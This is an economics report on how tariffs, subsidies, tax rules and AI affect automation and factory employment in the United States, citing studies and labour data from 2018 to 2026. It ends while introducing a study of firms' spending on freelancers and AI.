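Car makers argue that robots can take repetitive jobs that are hard to fill and will create skilled jobs maintaining the machines. Labour representatives expect fewer jobs. Both can be right about the same plant. Suppose a factory has 100 positions but only 90 workers, and machines take over the ten empty positions. Nobody loses a job, but the factory no longer hires ten more people. Whether the machines reduced employment depends on whether the factory could have filled those positions, and at what wage.

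The shrinking wage premium that Dicandia found is evidence against a general shortage of factory workers. Some manufacturers with real vacancies may be unable to raise pay and still compete with imports. Their vacancies reflect the work's value to the firm as much as any lack of workers.

Job openings supported the shortage argument much better in 2022 than they do now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly a million unfilled manufacturing jobs in the spring of that year, but fewer than half a million by 2025. Openings probably fell because manufacturers wanted fewer workers. If they had filled the jobs instead, factory employment should have risen, but it has fallen by roughly 200,000 since 2023. AI probably wasn't the main reason they wanted fewer workers, since openings had already dropped steeply by the end of 2023, when very few manufacturers used it.

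The shortage of people who can program and repair robots is more plausible, but automation increases the need for them, so the shortage can't be a reason to automate.

Some direct evidence shows that AI reduces hiring, though it isn't specific to factories. The New York Fed found that some firms in its region had scaled back hiring because of AI, while others had added workers to help them use it. Layoffs were uncommon, and retraining was the most common response. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the Census Bureau's national survey last winter, 2.3 percent of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. A firm that had cancelled plans to hire could truthfully report no change, so the survey could miss these cancellations, which matter most for the vacancy argument.

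Replacing a task was more common than cutting jobs. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 10.1 percent of American businesses with AI had used it to replace a task done by employees, and 16.1 percent had used it to replace software or equipment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more business functions or had invested more in changing their operations to suit it. After accounting for those differences, it finds no significant link between job cuts and employees' use of AI for their own tasks. Rebuilding inspection and parts handling around AI would therefore be a stronger sign that a manufacturer is about to cut jobs than employees using a chatbot to write emails.

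Some manufacturers also treat replacing workers as a goal in itself. Carscoops reported that General Motors grades its suppliers on how many workers they replace with robots. If the policy were meant only to deal with vacancies, GM would count the positions that suppliers could not fill.

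## How tariffs, subsidies and tax rules affect automation

A manufacturer that sells in the United States can have work done by American workers, by machines or abroad. Tariffs raise the cost of producing abroad, while subsidies and tax rules change the cost of plants and machines in the United States. Reshoring means moving production back to the United States or replacing imported inputs with domestic ones. It often involves automation, because manufacturers often moved the work abroad for cheaper labour.

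### A part that costs $10 abroad

Suppose a part costs $10 to make abroad, $14 in an American plant run by hand and $12 in an automated American plant. A 10 percent tariff raises the cost of the import to $11, so production stays abroad. A 25 percent tariff raises it to $12.50, which makes the automated plant the cheapest option, but the import still costs less than a part from the plant run by hand.

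If the foreign plant employs 100 people to make a million parts a year, and the automated plant needs only 30, the tariff eliminates 100 jobs abroad and creates 30 in the United States. The automated plant may need fewer than 30 people, since buyers now pay at least $12 for a part that used to cost $10. If they buy a tenth fewer parts, the plant needs 27.

A higher tariff would not bring back the other 70 jobs. Above 40 percent, making the part by hand in the United States would also be cheaper than importing it, but the firm would still save $2 a part by automating. A tariff on the part affects where the firm makes it, but doesn't change the relative cost of American workers and machines. Production by hand would return only if automation didn't work for that product, as in much of clothing manufacture.

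Now suppose that $3.20 of the automated plant's $12 cost per part goes to imported machinery and $2.70 to labour. A 25 percent tariff on machinery adds 80 cents, raising the cost to $12.80. This cancels the effect of the tariff on parts, so production stays abroad.

| Policy | Import | Automated US plant | US plant run by hand | US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | $10.00 | $12.00 | $14.00 | 0 |
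| 10% tariff on the part | $11.00 | $12.00 | $14.00 | 0 |
| 25% tariff on the part | $12.50 | $12.00 | $14.00 | 30 |
| 45% tariff on the part | $14.50 | $12.00 | $14.00 | 30 |
| 25% on the part, 15% on machinery | $12.50 | $12.48 | $14.00 | 30 |
| 25% on the part, 25% on machinery | $12.50 | $12.80 | $14.00 | 0 |
| 25% on the part, $30,000 a year for each US worker | $12.50 | $11.10 | $11.00 | 100 |

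The last row assumes that the plant run by hand also needs 100 workers. A subsidy for each worker makes that plant the cheapest, but it costs the government $3 million a year. The tariff alone would have created 30 jobs, so the subsidy adds 70, at about $43,000 a year each. A subsidy for machinery makes automation more attractive instead. The federal tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025, covers buildings and equipment but not wages.

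Many actual tariffs are closer to the 10 percent case. General tariffs in force since 24 July 2026 are 10 percent on many goods from the European Union, Mexico and other places, and 12.5 percent for Japan and South Korea, according to Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker*. Tariffs on particular products can be much higher. In November, the administration proposed further duties in response to what it considers excess manufacturing capacity abroad (IndustryWeek, *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China*, 2026).

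The firm will build the automated plant only if it also expects the tariff to last. If the tariff ended after the plant opened, the plant could keep selling at $10, because its costs other than machinery come to $8.80 a part. But the owner would recover only $1.20 of the $3.20 spent on machinery for each part, and would have done better not to build. A tariff that the next president might remove is therefore a weaker reason to invest than a permanent one.

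### Trade uncertainty and robots before 2025

Uncertainty could also push firms towards reshoring, since a firm that buys its inputs at home no longer has to worry about tariffs on them. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2024) model both possibilities in *Reshoring, Automation, and Labor Markets Under Trade Uncertainty*. The *Journal of International Economics* published a later version in 2025.

In the model, American firms can make inputs with unskilled workers or with robots run by skilled workers. Greater uncertainty about trade costs shifts demand towards domestic inputs, which encourages investment in robots. Households also save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates and makes robots cheaper to finance. However, uncertainty also gives firms a reason to delay spending money they can't get back. With the model's parameter values, the first two effects are stronger, so automation and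 unemployment among unskilled workers both increase.

Automation can hurt workers even where a firm doesn't buy a robot, because a firm that could automate a vacancy has less need to fill it, so the applicant has less bargaining power over wages. The effect on jobs is less certain than the effect on robot adoption. In the model, unemployment falls at first when automation starts from a lower level. When uncertainty is almost permanent, reshoring initially raises unskilled employment, and automation outweighs that gain only later.

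To test the model, Firooz and colleagues used an index of trade policy uncertainty based on how often major American newspapers discuss it. The index is the same for every industry, so they compared industries that depended on imported inputs to different degrees. They measured this dependence as imported inputs' share of each industry's output in 2004, before the later changes in trade policy.

The San Francisco Fed's *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?* (2025) finds that when trade uncertainty rose between 2004 and 2022, the industries more exposed to it cut imported inputs more and added more robots than other industries did. Their productivity also rose. Employment changed by about the same amount in both groups, probably because automation created some jobs and eliminated others.

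The 2024 draft gives a better idea of the size of these effects, though its data end in 2018. Suppose imported inputs were initially 5 percent of output in one industry and 15 percent in another. If the uncertainty index doubles, the estimates imply that robot density rises about 44 percent more in the second industry. Relative to the first industry, the second's share of imported inputs falls about 6 percent, its output per worker rises about 2 percent, and its employment falls about 1 percent, with a margin of error from a 4 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

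The effect on robots looks large partly because some industries had very few. The lowest density in the data is under two robots per million workers, so adding even a few machines there is a large percentage increase. The robot estimates also cover only 12 industries, and Firooz and colleagues describe their evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

They also tried to isolate the part of the employment effect that came from robots by using trade uncertainty to predict each industry's robot density, then relating employment to the predicted density. In the two-industry example, this method gives a relative fall in employment of about 1.7 percent, and the margin of error excludes zero. Value added hardly changed, so productivity rose mainly because the industry employed fewer people. But the method attributes the whole difference in employment to robots. If the exposed industries also lost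 export orders because of a trade dispute, the estimate would include the resulting job losses.

Like the comparisons between commuting zones, all of these estimates are relative, so they miss any effect common to every industry. The San Francisco Fed cites other research finding that uncertainty lowers total investment and production, and cautions that some of its own estimates are imprecise. Uncertainty also rose in the late 2010s while the United States was imposing tariffs on China, which makes it hard to separate the effect of worry about future tariffs from the effect of actual ones. The data end before the much larger rise in uncertainty in April 2025. The estimates support the prediction that reshoring increases the use of robots, but they can't show how many jobs the recent tariffs created or eliminated.

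### American robots and Mexican jobs

Automation can also bring production back to the United States without any change in trade policy. If better robots cut the automated plant's cost from $12 to $9.50, production of the part returns even without a tariff, and the 100 foreign workers still lose their jobs.

In *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), Marius Faber looked for such losses in Mexico by comparing local labour markets between 1990 and 2015. Faber's measure of exposure to American robots was much like the one Acemoglu and Restrepo used within the United States. Employment did worse where export industries were more exposed. Exports and the number of exporting plants also fell there relative to other places, as one would expect if American plants had taken over some of the work.

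American robots could also have helped Mexican suppliers, because a car maker that cuts its costs and sells more cars needs more parts. Faber's results suggest that the lost work outweighed any such gain. But Mexican exporters were also losing American customers to China in the same period, so the effect of robots is difficult to isolate. The study also doesn't measure how many American jobs the returning work created. Faber found job losses in Mexico, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found them in the United States, which suggests that the same robots could reduce employment in both countries.

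Whether robots can do the work seems to matter for reshoring in general. *Global Value Chains in a World of Uncertainty and Automation*, a CESifo working paper, finds that uncertainty in developing countries led firms to move production back to rich countries only where industrial robots had made this economically feasible. In the example, a firm that could not automate would have to pay $14 to replace a supplier that charges $10, and few firms would pay 40 percent more to avoid a risk.

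### Tariffs on robots and machinery

In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery. It acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Such investigations can take up to 270 days. White & Case expected that tariffs might follow by the spring of 2026 (*Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*).

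President Trump announced the outcome on 28 October 2026 in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). The Commerce Department found that the imports threaten national security, but Trump set no tariffs for now, according to *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026). Officials must negotiate with trading partners and update the president within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, Trump could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or start a programme to encourage investment in American production.

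Imported robots already face a tariff because they contain steel and aluminium. The aluminium extruders' trade association AEC (2026) lists industrial robots and metalworking machining centres among the goods covered by the metals tariffs of April 2026. Many of these goods face the duty only if the metal makes up at least 15 percent of their weight, which is true of almost any robot arm. The total duty on fixed industrial machinery is generally 15 percent, according to MTA's *U.S. Section 232 tariff measures April update*.

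This rate is a reduction from 25 percent that lasts until 31 December 2027, according to the White House's *Annex III* (2026). In the table above, the automated plant makes the part for two cents less than the import costs at 15 percent, but at 25 percent production stays abroad. Few real decisions are this close, but the deadline gives firms a reason to import machinery before 2028.

The tariff matters less for the robot cell described earlier. If the $100,000 arm is the only imported component, a 15 percent tariff adds $15,000. That raises the cell's yearly cost by about $2,600, compared with a saving of $40,000 when the cell replaces two operators. A plant full of imported machine tools would face a much larger increase.

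Supporters of machinery tariffs want the United States to depend less on foreign suppliers. The White House argues that American companies don't make enough machinery to meet national security needs, including the production of aircraft, ships and munitions. A tariff could help domestic machine makers grow, but factories would pay more for machinery in the meantime. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025. American output would have to grow by at least 63 percent to replace those imports, and Sun found no American company that builds certain precision machines in volume.

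The administration has already made concessions to factories that buy machinery. President Trump temporarily changed the tariffs on mobile industrial equipment, citing the needs of American businesses and factories as a reason (*Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, Federal Register, 2026). The total duty on this equipment is now generally 15 percent for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and several other partners.

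A3, the American robot industry's trade association, opposes tariffs on robots, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 urges Trump administration not to impose robotics tariffs*. In its comments to the government, A3 asks instead for tax credits to help cover the cost of systems integration and training. Its members would profit from such credits, but the proposal addresses integration, which is a bigger obstacle to automation than the price of the robot arm.

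### What full expensing changes

Full expensing lets a firm write off the whole price of a machine in the year it starts using it. The 2017 tax law introduced it for most equipment, including robots, and began phasing it out in 2023. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored it permanently in 2025.

Full expensing raises z, the present value of the write-offs, to 1 in the user cost formula. With a tax rate of 21 percent and a z of 0.85, the tax factor is (1 − 0.21 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.21), or about 1.04. With full expensing it is 1. The price-related part of a machine's yearly cost therefore falls by just under 4 percent.

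For the robot cell, this saves about $2,800 a year, only slightly more than a 15 percent tariff on the arm adds to the annual cost. In the reshoring example, it cuts the machinery cost of each part by about 12 cents from $3.20, so a tariff of about 19 percent, rather than 20 percent, would be enough to bring production home. The timing may matter more to a firm that is short of cash, because writing off a $400,000 cell at once cuts the first year's tax bill by $84,000 if the firm has enough taxable profit.

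The 2025 law also extends full expensing to new factory buildings, if construction starts after 19 January 2025 and before 2029 and the building is in use before 2031. Firms normally write off such buildings over 39 years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, that gives a z of about 0.30 and a tax factor of 1.18, so full expensing cuts the building's yearly cost by about 16 percent. This is a much larger change than the one for equipment, but it does less to favour machines over workers, because a plant run by hand also needs a building.

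### The tilt towards machines

Full expensing lets companies deduct the cost of machines from taxable income immediately, as they do wages. But employers and workers also pay payroll taxes on wages, and workers pay income tax on them. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that these and other taxes took at least 25.5 percent of labour income in the 2010s. They put the comparable rate for equipment and software at about 10 percent, falling to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

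Borrowing increases the tax incentive to automate, because a firm can usually deduct the interest as well. If the plant finances its robot cell with a loan at 8 percent, the interest rate after tax is 6.3 percent. Combined with full expensing, this lowers the yearly payments from about $70,000 to $65,000, which is less than the cell would cost if there were no taxes. A limit on interest deductions reduces the benefit for heavily indebted firms.

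Suppose an operator costs a plant $90,000 a year, including $23,000 in tax, and an automated cell that does the same work costs $85,000 a year, including $4,000 in tax. The plant saves $5,000 a year by buying the cell. But the cell uses $81,000 worth of resources to replace work for which the operator received $67,000. If the operator would gladly work for that pay but finds no other job, society loses about $14,000 a year. There is no such loss if the operator moves to an equally productive job, so the argument depends on how many displaced workers stay out of work.

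Acemoglu and colleagues would therefore tax labour less and capital more. In their model, moving from the tax system of the 2010s to optimal rates would raise employment by 4.02 percent. But *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett, Ohrn and colleagues, 2021) found that an earlier tax break, which let firms write off investment faster, raised both investment and employment. The study compared manufacturing plants in industries that gained more from the tax break with plants in industries that gained less. Wages and productivity did not rise.

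Lower machine costs seem to have led those plants to expand, which required more production workers. This is evidence that tax breaks for equipment don't always reduce factory employment. But the evidence covers all kinds of equipment, including machines that don't take over any worker's tasks. A tax break could raise employment overall and still encourage some firms to buy robots that save little. The plants also made their choices before physical AI, which could make machines a closer substitute for production workers.

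### Proposals to tax automation

In 2017 Bill Gates suggested that a robot doing a factory worker's job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker. The same year, South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation, and newspapers described the reduction as the first robot tax. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large companies in 2025.

One argument for a robot tax is that it would offset existing policies that favour machines over workers. It could also raise money for displaced workers and slow automation enough to give them time to adjust. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, found that a tax is worthwhile in their model while workers who trained for routine jobs are still in the labour force. Once those workers retire, the best rate in the model is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations.

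The best tax rate on robots may be low. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) weighed robots' effect on wage inequality against the output lost by discouraging their use, and estimated a rate of between 1 and 3.7 percent. The current 15 percent duty on imported robots is several times higher. For a factory with no domestic supplier, it works like a robot tax, although it has a different purpose and exempts robots made in the United States.

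Critics object that tax authorities would struggle to define a robot. A welding arm is clearly a robot, but a computer-controlled lathe or a program that schedules production can also replace workers. Firms would have a reason to buy whatever fell just outside the definition. A robot tax could also push production abroad. In the reshoring example, a 25 percent tax on the machinery has the same effect as the 25 percent tariff and keeps all 30 jobs out of the United States.

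Cutting taxes on labour would weaken the incentive to automate without requiring a definition of a robot. If labour costs fell by 10 percent, the part would cost $13.10 in the plant run by hand and $11.73 in the automated one. Both plants would compete better with the import, and the gap between them would narrow from $2 to $1.37, but in this example the firm would still automate. The government would also have to replace the lost revenue.

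Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3 percent of the revenue from AI models. For the AI agent that cost $2.39 per task, that would be about 7 cents a task. Such a tax could raise money, but it would hardly affect a firm's choice between the agent and a person, because the software costs so little to run.

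## Factory employment under tariffs and subsidies since 2018

The United States raised tariffs steeply in 2018 and 2019 and again in 2025. In between, Congress subsidised new chip and battery plants. Economists have had the most time to study the first tariffs, which began with washing machines, solar panels, steel and aluminium and spread to a large share of Chinese goods. Those tariffs did not bring back factory jobs. The effect of the 2025 tariffs is less clear, partly because factory employment fell that year and then rose in 2026.

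### Protection, dearer inputs and retaliation

A tariff on steel protects American steelmakers but raises costs for American appliance makers, and other countries may retaliate with tariffs on American goods. In *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, Flaaen and Pierce (2025) estimated these three effects separately. For each manufacturing industry, they measured protection as the share of American purchases of the industry's products that were imports facing a new tariff. They measured input costs as the share of the industry's costs spent on such imports, and retaliation as the share of its output that was exported and faced a new foreign tariff. By September 2018, the shares for household appliance makers were 18 percent for protection, 4.4 percent for input costs and 4.7 percent for retaliation.

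Flaaen and Pierce then compared employment in industries with higher and lower scores, after removing each industry's trend from 2017.

| Channel | Coefficient (standard error) | Implied effect on factory jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from imports | 0.31 (0.17) | +0.3% |
| Dearer inputs | −3.09 (0.87) | −1.8% |
| Foreign retaliation | −4.48 (1.68) | −1.0% |
| All three | | −2.6%, or about 320,000 jobs |

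For a given amount of exposure, employment fell most in response to retaliatory tariffs, but industries were less exposed to them, so higher input costs eliminated more jobs overall. Both losses are statistically significant, while the gain from protection is uncertain and could be zero.

Higher input costs mainly reduced hiring and had no significant effect on the number of people leaving their jobs. Retaliatory tariffs mainly increased the number of people leaving and had no significant effect on hiring. Most of the estimated loss therefore came from jobs that manufacturers never filled, which layoff counts do not include.

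The 320,000 jobs are a shortfall compared with what factory employment would have been without the tariffs. Actual factory employment grew through much of 2018 and then stalled. The figure is also based on extending a comparison between industries to the whole manufacturing sector. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Flaaen and Pierce cautioned that such comparisons leave out effects on the economy as a whole.

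Factory production did not change detectably, which Flaaen and Pierce attribute to manufacturers working through record order backlogs. Producing the same output with fewer workers would raise measured productivity, which could be mistaken for automation even if no factory had installed new machines.

### Local employment up to 2023

Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, followed employment in 722 commuting zones for five years after the tariffs began. Average US tariffs on Chinese goods rose from 3.1 to 21.0 percent in 2018 and 2019 and then changed little until 2025, so firms had time to adjust. Yet places whose industries gained protection had no clear increase in employment by the end of either 2019 or 2023.

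Through 2019, the import tariffs raised the employment-to-population ratio by an estimated 0.05 percentage points on average. Retaliation lowered it by an estimated 0.07 points, and the government's $23 billion in payments to farmers raised it by an estimated 0.01. Over the whole period to 2023, the estimated gain from import tariffs was 0.07 points, and the estimated loss from retaliation shrank to about 0.01.

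The margin of error for the 0.07 estimate ranges from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.2, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate gain in total local employment. But the positive estimates came mostly from services. Within manufacturing, employment was flat in industries that bought little from tariff-protected suppliers. In industries that bought more, such as machinery and fabricated metals, the estimate was negative and became more negative by 2023, though it was also imprecise.

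That pattern fits Flaaen and Pierce's finding about input costs. Neither study found a clear gain in factory jobs, but they differ on whether the tariffs reduced employment overall, partly because a single commuting zone can contain both a steel mill that gains and a machinery plant that loses.

### Investment and jobs at subsidised plants

President Biden signed two subsidy laws in August 2022. The CHIPS Act offered grants and a tax credit for semiconductor plants, and the Inflation Reduction Act offered tax credits for making batteries, solar panels and other clean-energy goods. Spending on factory construction rose from about $82 billion in 2021 to $236 billion in 2024, then slipped to $224 billion in 2025, according to the *2026 Reshoring Index* (2026), an annual report by the consultancy Kearney.

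Kearney's text gives these amounts as millions of dollars a month, but they match the Census Bureau's construction series, which states each month's spending at an annual rate. Kearney's claim that manufacturers have invested $11.3 trillion since 2020 seems to come from adding up these annual rates month by month, which makes the total twelve times too large. The correct sum for 2020 to 2025 is about $0.94 trillion.

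Chip plants need a large investment for each job. When the Commerce Department finalised a grant of up to $6.6 billion for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in November 2024, it expected the company to invest more than $65 billion in Arizona and create about 6,000 permanent manufacturing jobs, or nearly $11 million per job. Panasonic planned to spend $4 billion on a battery plant in De Soto, Kansas, with up to 4,000 jobs, or about $1 million per job.

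TSMC reported in March 2025 that it employed more than 3,000 people in Arizona, about half the number promised. Only the first of three planned plants was in production, so this was not necessarily a shortfall. Clean-energy projects have been less secure. Kearney reports that makers of electric vehicles and batteries cancelled more projects in the first quarter of 2025 than in the previous two years combined. Nearly half of the clean-technology factories due to open in 2025 faced delays or cancellation. Lists of announced jobs are therefore a poor guide to hiring unless they exclude cancelled plants.

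### Factory jobs since April 2025

The 2025 tariffs were much larger than those of 2018 and applied to almost every trading partner. By December 2025, tariff revenue as a share of GDP was higher than under the Smoot-Hawley tariffs of the 1930s, as Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) calculate.

The first BLS estimates showed factories losing 72,000 jobs between April and December 2025 (Brookings, *Not your grandfather's factory*) and 94,000 over the full year to December (Plant Services, *Jobs report*, 2026). The BLS has since benchmarked its series. The revised figures on FRED, as of May 2026, show employment falling from 12.625 million in July 2025 to 12.593 million in November, or about 8,000 jobs a month, and reaching its low point in December.

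In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind most of the new tariffs did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Tariffs on specific products, such as steel and cars, rest on different laws and stayed in force. The administration replaced the emergency-powers tariffs first with a 10 percent tariff on most imports, under a law that allows such a tariff for only 150 days, and then with the general tariffs of 24 July. The new rates for many European, Japanese and Korean goods are lower than the 15 percent rate of late 2025.

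Factory employment began to rise steadily in June. The figures below are monthly changes in factory jobs from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) payroll survey. The May to July figures come from FRED, the August to October figures from the BLS, and the November figure from Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Change in factory jobs | Date of the estimate |
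|---|---|---|
| May | −2,000 | 2 October |
| June | +13,000 | 2 October |
| July | +20,000 | 2 October |
| August | +21,000 (previously +15,000) | 6 November |
| September | +13,000 (previously +9,000) | 6 November |
| October | +19,000 | 6 November |
| November | +13,000 | 4 December |

Manufacturing employment rose by 117,000 jobs between its low in December 2025 and November 2026, according to BLS figures reported in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026). A month earlier, the BLS had put the gain since the low at 101,000. November added 13,000 of the 16,000 difference, so the BLS must have revised September and October up by a combined 3,000 or so. It revised those two months down by 78,000 for the economy as a whole (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)).

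The BLS expects its benchmark revision, due in February 2027, to cut the March 2026 employment level by 67,000. The bureau normally spreads such a correction evenly over the preceding twelve months, so the revision would add about 50,000 to the job losses between April and December 2025. The gain since December would shrink from 117,000 to about 100,000.

Some of the recent hiring is in industries that the federal government has protected or subsidised. Primary metals manufacturers added 4,000 jobs in October and 2,000 in November, and makers of semiconductors and other electronic components added 3,000 in November. The gains were fairly broad. The BLS diffusion index, which is above 50 when more industries are adding jobs than cutting them, was 62.5 for manufacturing in October, up from 45.8 a year earlier.

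The timing makes it hard to credit the 2025 tariffs with the rise in factory employment. Employment fell while they were in force and rose mainly after the court struck most of them down. But plants begun earlier may have started hiring in 2026, and demand for AI equipment may have raised employment at computer and electronics makers, which added 7,000 jobs in October.

### ADP's figures and the missing production jobs

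Chinn questioned the recovery in December 2026 because ADP's count of factory jobs had been flat for about eight months.

The BLS gain of 117,000 is only about 0.9 percent of factory employment. ADP could miss a change that small if its clients hired slightly less than other manufacturers. The BLS model could also have overestimated hiring at new firms. The expected downward revision for March 2026 shows that the survey's estimates had been somewhat too high, but most of the gains came after March. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages is more complete and will be a much better test once it covers the summer and autumn.

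Using official BLS data rather than ADP's, Chinn also points out that the number of production and nonsupervisory workers has barely recovered. If total factory employment rose while that number hardly changed, most of the added jobs went to managers, engineers and office staff.

Highly automated plants could produce this pattern, since they need engineers and technicians more than assemblers. Companies could also produce it by hiring planners and engineers a year before a new plant opens, or by staffing assembly lines through an agency. The figures do not show which of these happened, but they make it hard to describe the recovery as a return of blue-collar factory work.

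### Imports, capacity and the reshoring index

The consultancy Kearney bases its Reshoring Index on US imports of manufactured goods from 14 low-cost Asian countries and regions, divided by the output of American factories. That ratio rose from 13.29 percent in 2024 to 14.15 percent in 2025. Kearney reports the change as −86, in hundredths of a percentage point, with the minus sign indicating greater reliance on imports.

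The index is a flawed measure of reshoring because it also improves when a company moves production from China to Mexico, which reduces imports from Asia. Total imports are a better check. Kearney's figures, which draw on official trade data, show that imports of manufactured goods from all countries rose 4.6 percent in 2025, from $2.85 trillion to $2.98 trillion.

That increase of $133 billion came entirely from computers and electronics. Imports of these rose by $161 billion, partly because of expensive servers for AI, while imports of everything else fell by about $28 billion, or a little over 1 percent. Companies had also rushed to build up stocks in the first quarter, before the main tariffs began. Outside electronics, the tariffs may have reduced imports slightly, but American factories did not make up the difference. Their output fell by 0.4 percent in 2025 on Kearney's measure.

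| Measure | Change | Period | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory construction, per year | $82 billion to $224 billion | 2021–2025 | Census Bureau |
| Manufacturing capacity | +1.5% | 2021–2025 | Federal Reserve |
| Share of capacity in use | 77.6% to 75.4% | 2022–2025 | Federal Reserve |
| Imports of manufactured goods | +4.6% | 2024–2025 | US International Trade Commission |
| Factory employment | 12.8 million to 12.6 million | 2024–2025 | BLS |

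Investment nearly tripled but capacity hardly grew, partly because chip plants take time to finish and partly because much investment replaces old equipment. In a European Investment Bank survey that Kearney cites, American manufacturers put 48 percent of their investment into replacement.

In Kearney's survey of executives, 75 percent said they had switched from China to other low-cost countries, and only 20 percent were looking at more domestic production. Kearney's cost estimates for a laptop help to explain the choice. If making it entirely in the United States costs 100, importing it costs 67 to 75, even after tariffs. Assembling it in the United States from imported parts costs 106 to 114, so tariffs on parts can make assembly, the first step towards reshoring, uneconomic.

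### Is it too early to judge?

Supporters of the 2025 tariffs can argue that the costs come before the jobs because factories take years to plan and build. This is clearly true for semiconductors. The Chicago Fed's *The Short-Run Employment Effects of the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* (2026) also warns that firms may adjust overtime and temporary staff before hiring permanent workers.

The tariffs that began in 2018 brought no measurable gain in factory jobs over five years, which is evidence against expecting much from just giving the newer tariffs more time. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier tariffs fell mostly on China, so companies could avoid them by buying from Vietnam or Mexico. Tariffs on nearly every country are harder to avoid, although Kearney's survey suggests that companies were still finding ways to do so.

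A wave of new plants should appear in construction spending before it appears in employment. Most of the boom in factory construction came before the tariffs of 2025, and spending fell 5 percent that year. Some manufacturers could also have expanded without a new plant. In February 2026, the share of factory capacity in use was 3.1 percentage points below its long-run average. If the tariffs had shifted many orders to American producers, those with idle machines could have hired within months. Some of the idle capacity was probably in industries that would not have gained orders, but that can't be true of all of it.

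For 2018 and 2019 there is strong evidence that higher input costs reduced factory jobs, though only after a delay. The evidence for 2025 is much weaker. The Chicago Fed compared employment growth across industries from April to December 2025 with growth in the months before. Within manufacturing, an increase of 1 percentage point in tariff costs was associated with about 985 fewer jobs a month, while the same increase in protection was associated with about 1,066 more. Neither estimate was statistically significant. There are only 18 manufacturing industries in the comparison, and the most protected ones usually also pay the most for inputs, so even a substantial effect would be hard to detect with this method.

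Input costs could still matter greatly for some industries. Brookings cites estimates that chemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers import 33 percent of their inputs and equipment, and that makers of transportation equipment import 27 percent. New plants in these industries would face the same higher costs as existing ones, so opening them would not solve the problem.

The defence is therefore reasonable for chip plants already under construction. Extending it to manufacturing in general would require evidence that the tariffs have led firms to start building, which the 2025 construction figures do not provide.

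### How much of the outcome is due to automation?

Kearney suggests that investment in robots and AI explains why manufacturers needed fewer workers in 2025. By its figures, output fell by 0.4 percent and employment by about 200,000. If output per worker had stayed the same, the fall in output would have removed roughly 50,000 jobs. The other 150,000 job losses correspond to higher output per worker.

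The remainder is not an estimate of jobs lost to automation, because output per worker also rises when weak plants close or when higher steel prices lead manufacturers to stop filling vacancies. The employment figures are also rounded to the nearest 100,000, so the true remainder could be anywhere from 50,000 to 250,000.

Robots could account for some of it. American firms installed 38,000 of them in 2025. At the older estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, they would eliminate about 125,000 jobs across the economy. But many of those robots replaced old ones, and studies of more recent years have not found the same losses.

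The tariff studies do not measure automation separately. If a manufacturer responded to higher steel prices by buying a robot, Flaaen and Pierce's method would count the lost jobs as an effect of input costs. This evidence is not enough to estimate what share of the job losses since 2018 was due to automation. The job gains of 2026 don't show that automation has stopped displacing workers, since a manufacturer can hire engineers for a new plant in the same year that it replaces assemblers in an old one.

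## What firms spend on AI and on outside labour

A firm can stop using freelancers without dismissing anyone, by no longer offering them work. If AI is replacing paid work done on a computer, the change should therefore appear early in what firms pay freelancers, most of whom payroll statistics leave out. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked for this change in data from Ramp, the author's employer, which handles companies' card payments and bills.

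Stevens tracked what the same firms paid from 2021 to 2025 to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 percent in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 made no marketplace payments three years later.

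These totals are weak evidence that AI replaced freelancers. The AI share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the AI spending can't have come from freelance budgets. Spending on freelance marketplaces began to shrink in dollars only around the third quarter of 2024. Before that, its share fell because firms' other spending grew faster.

The choice of firms also exaggerates the decline. Stevens kept only firms that had paid a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Some would have stopped paying anyway when a project ended, and the sample leaves out firms that began using freelancers later.

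### Comparing heavy and light users of freelancers

To get closer to cause and effect, Stevens used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Firms that relied heavily on freelancers had the most to gain from trying AI, so they should have changed their spending most. The model is:

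*Share of spending = firm effect + quarter effect + extra change for the firm's group in that quarter*

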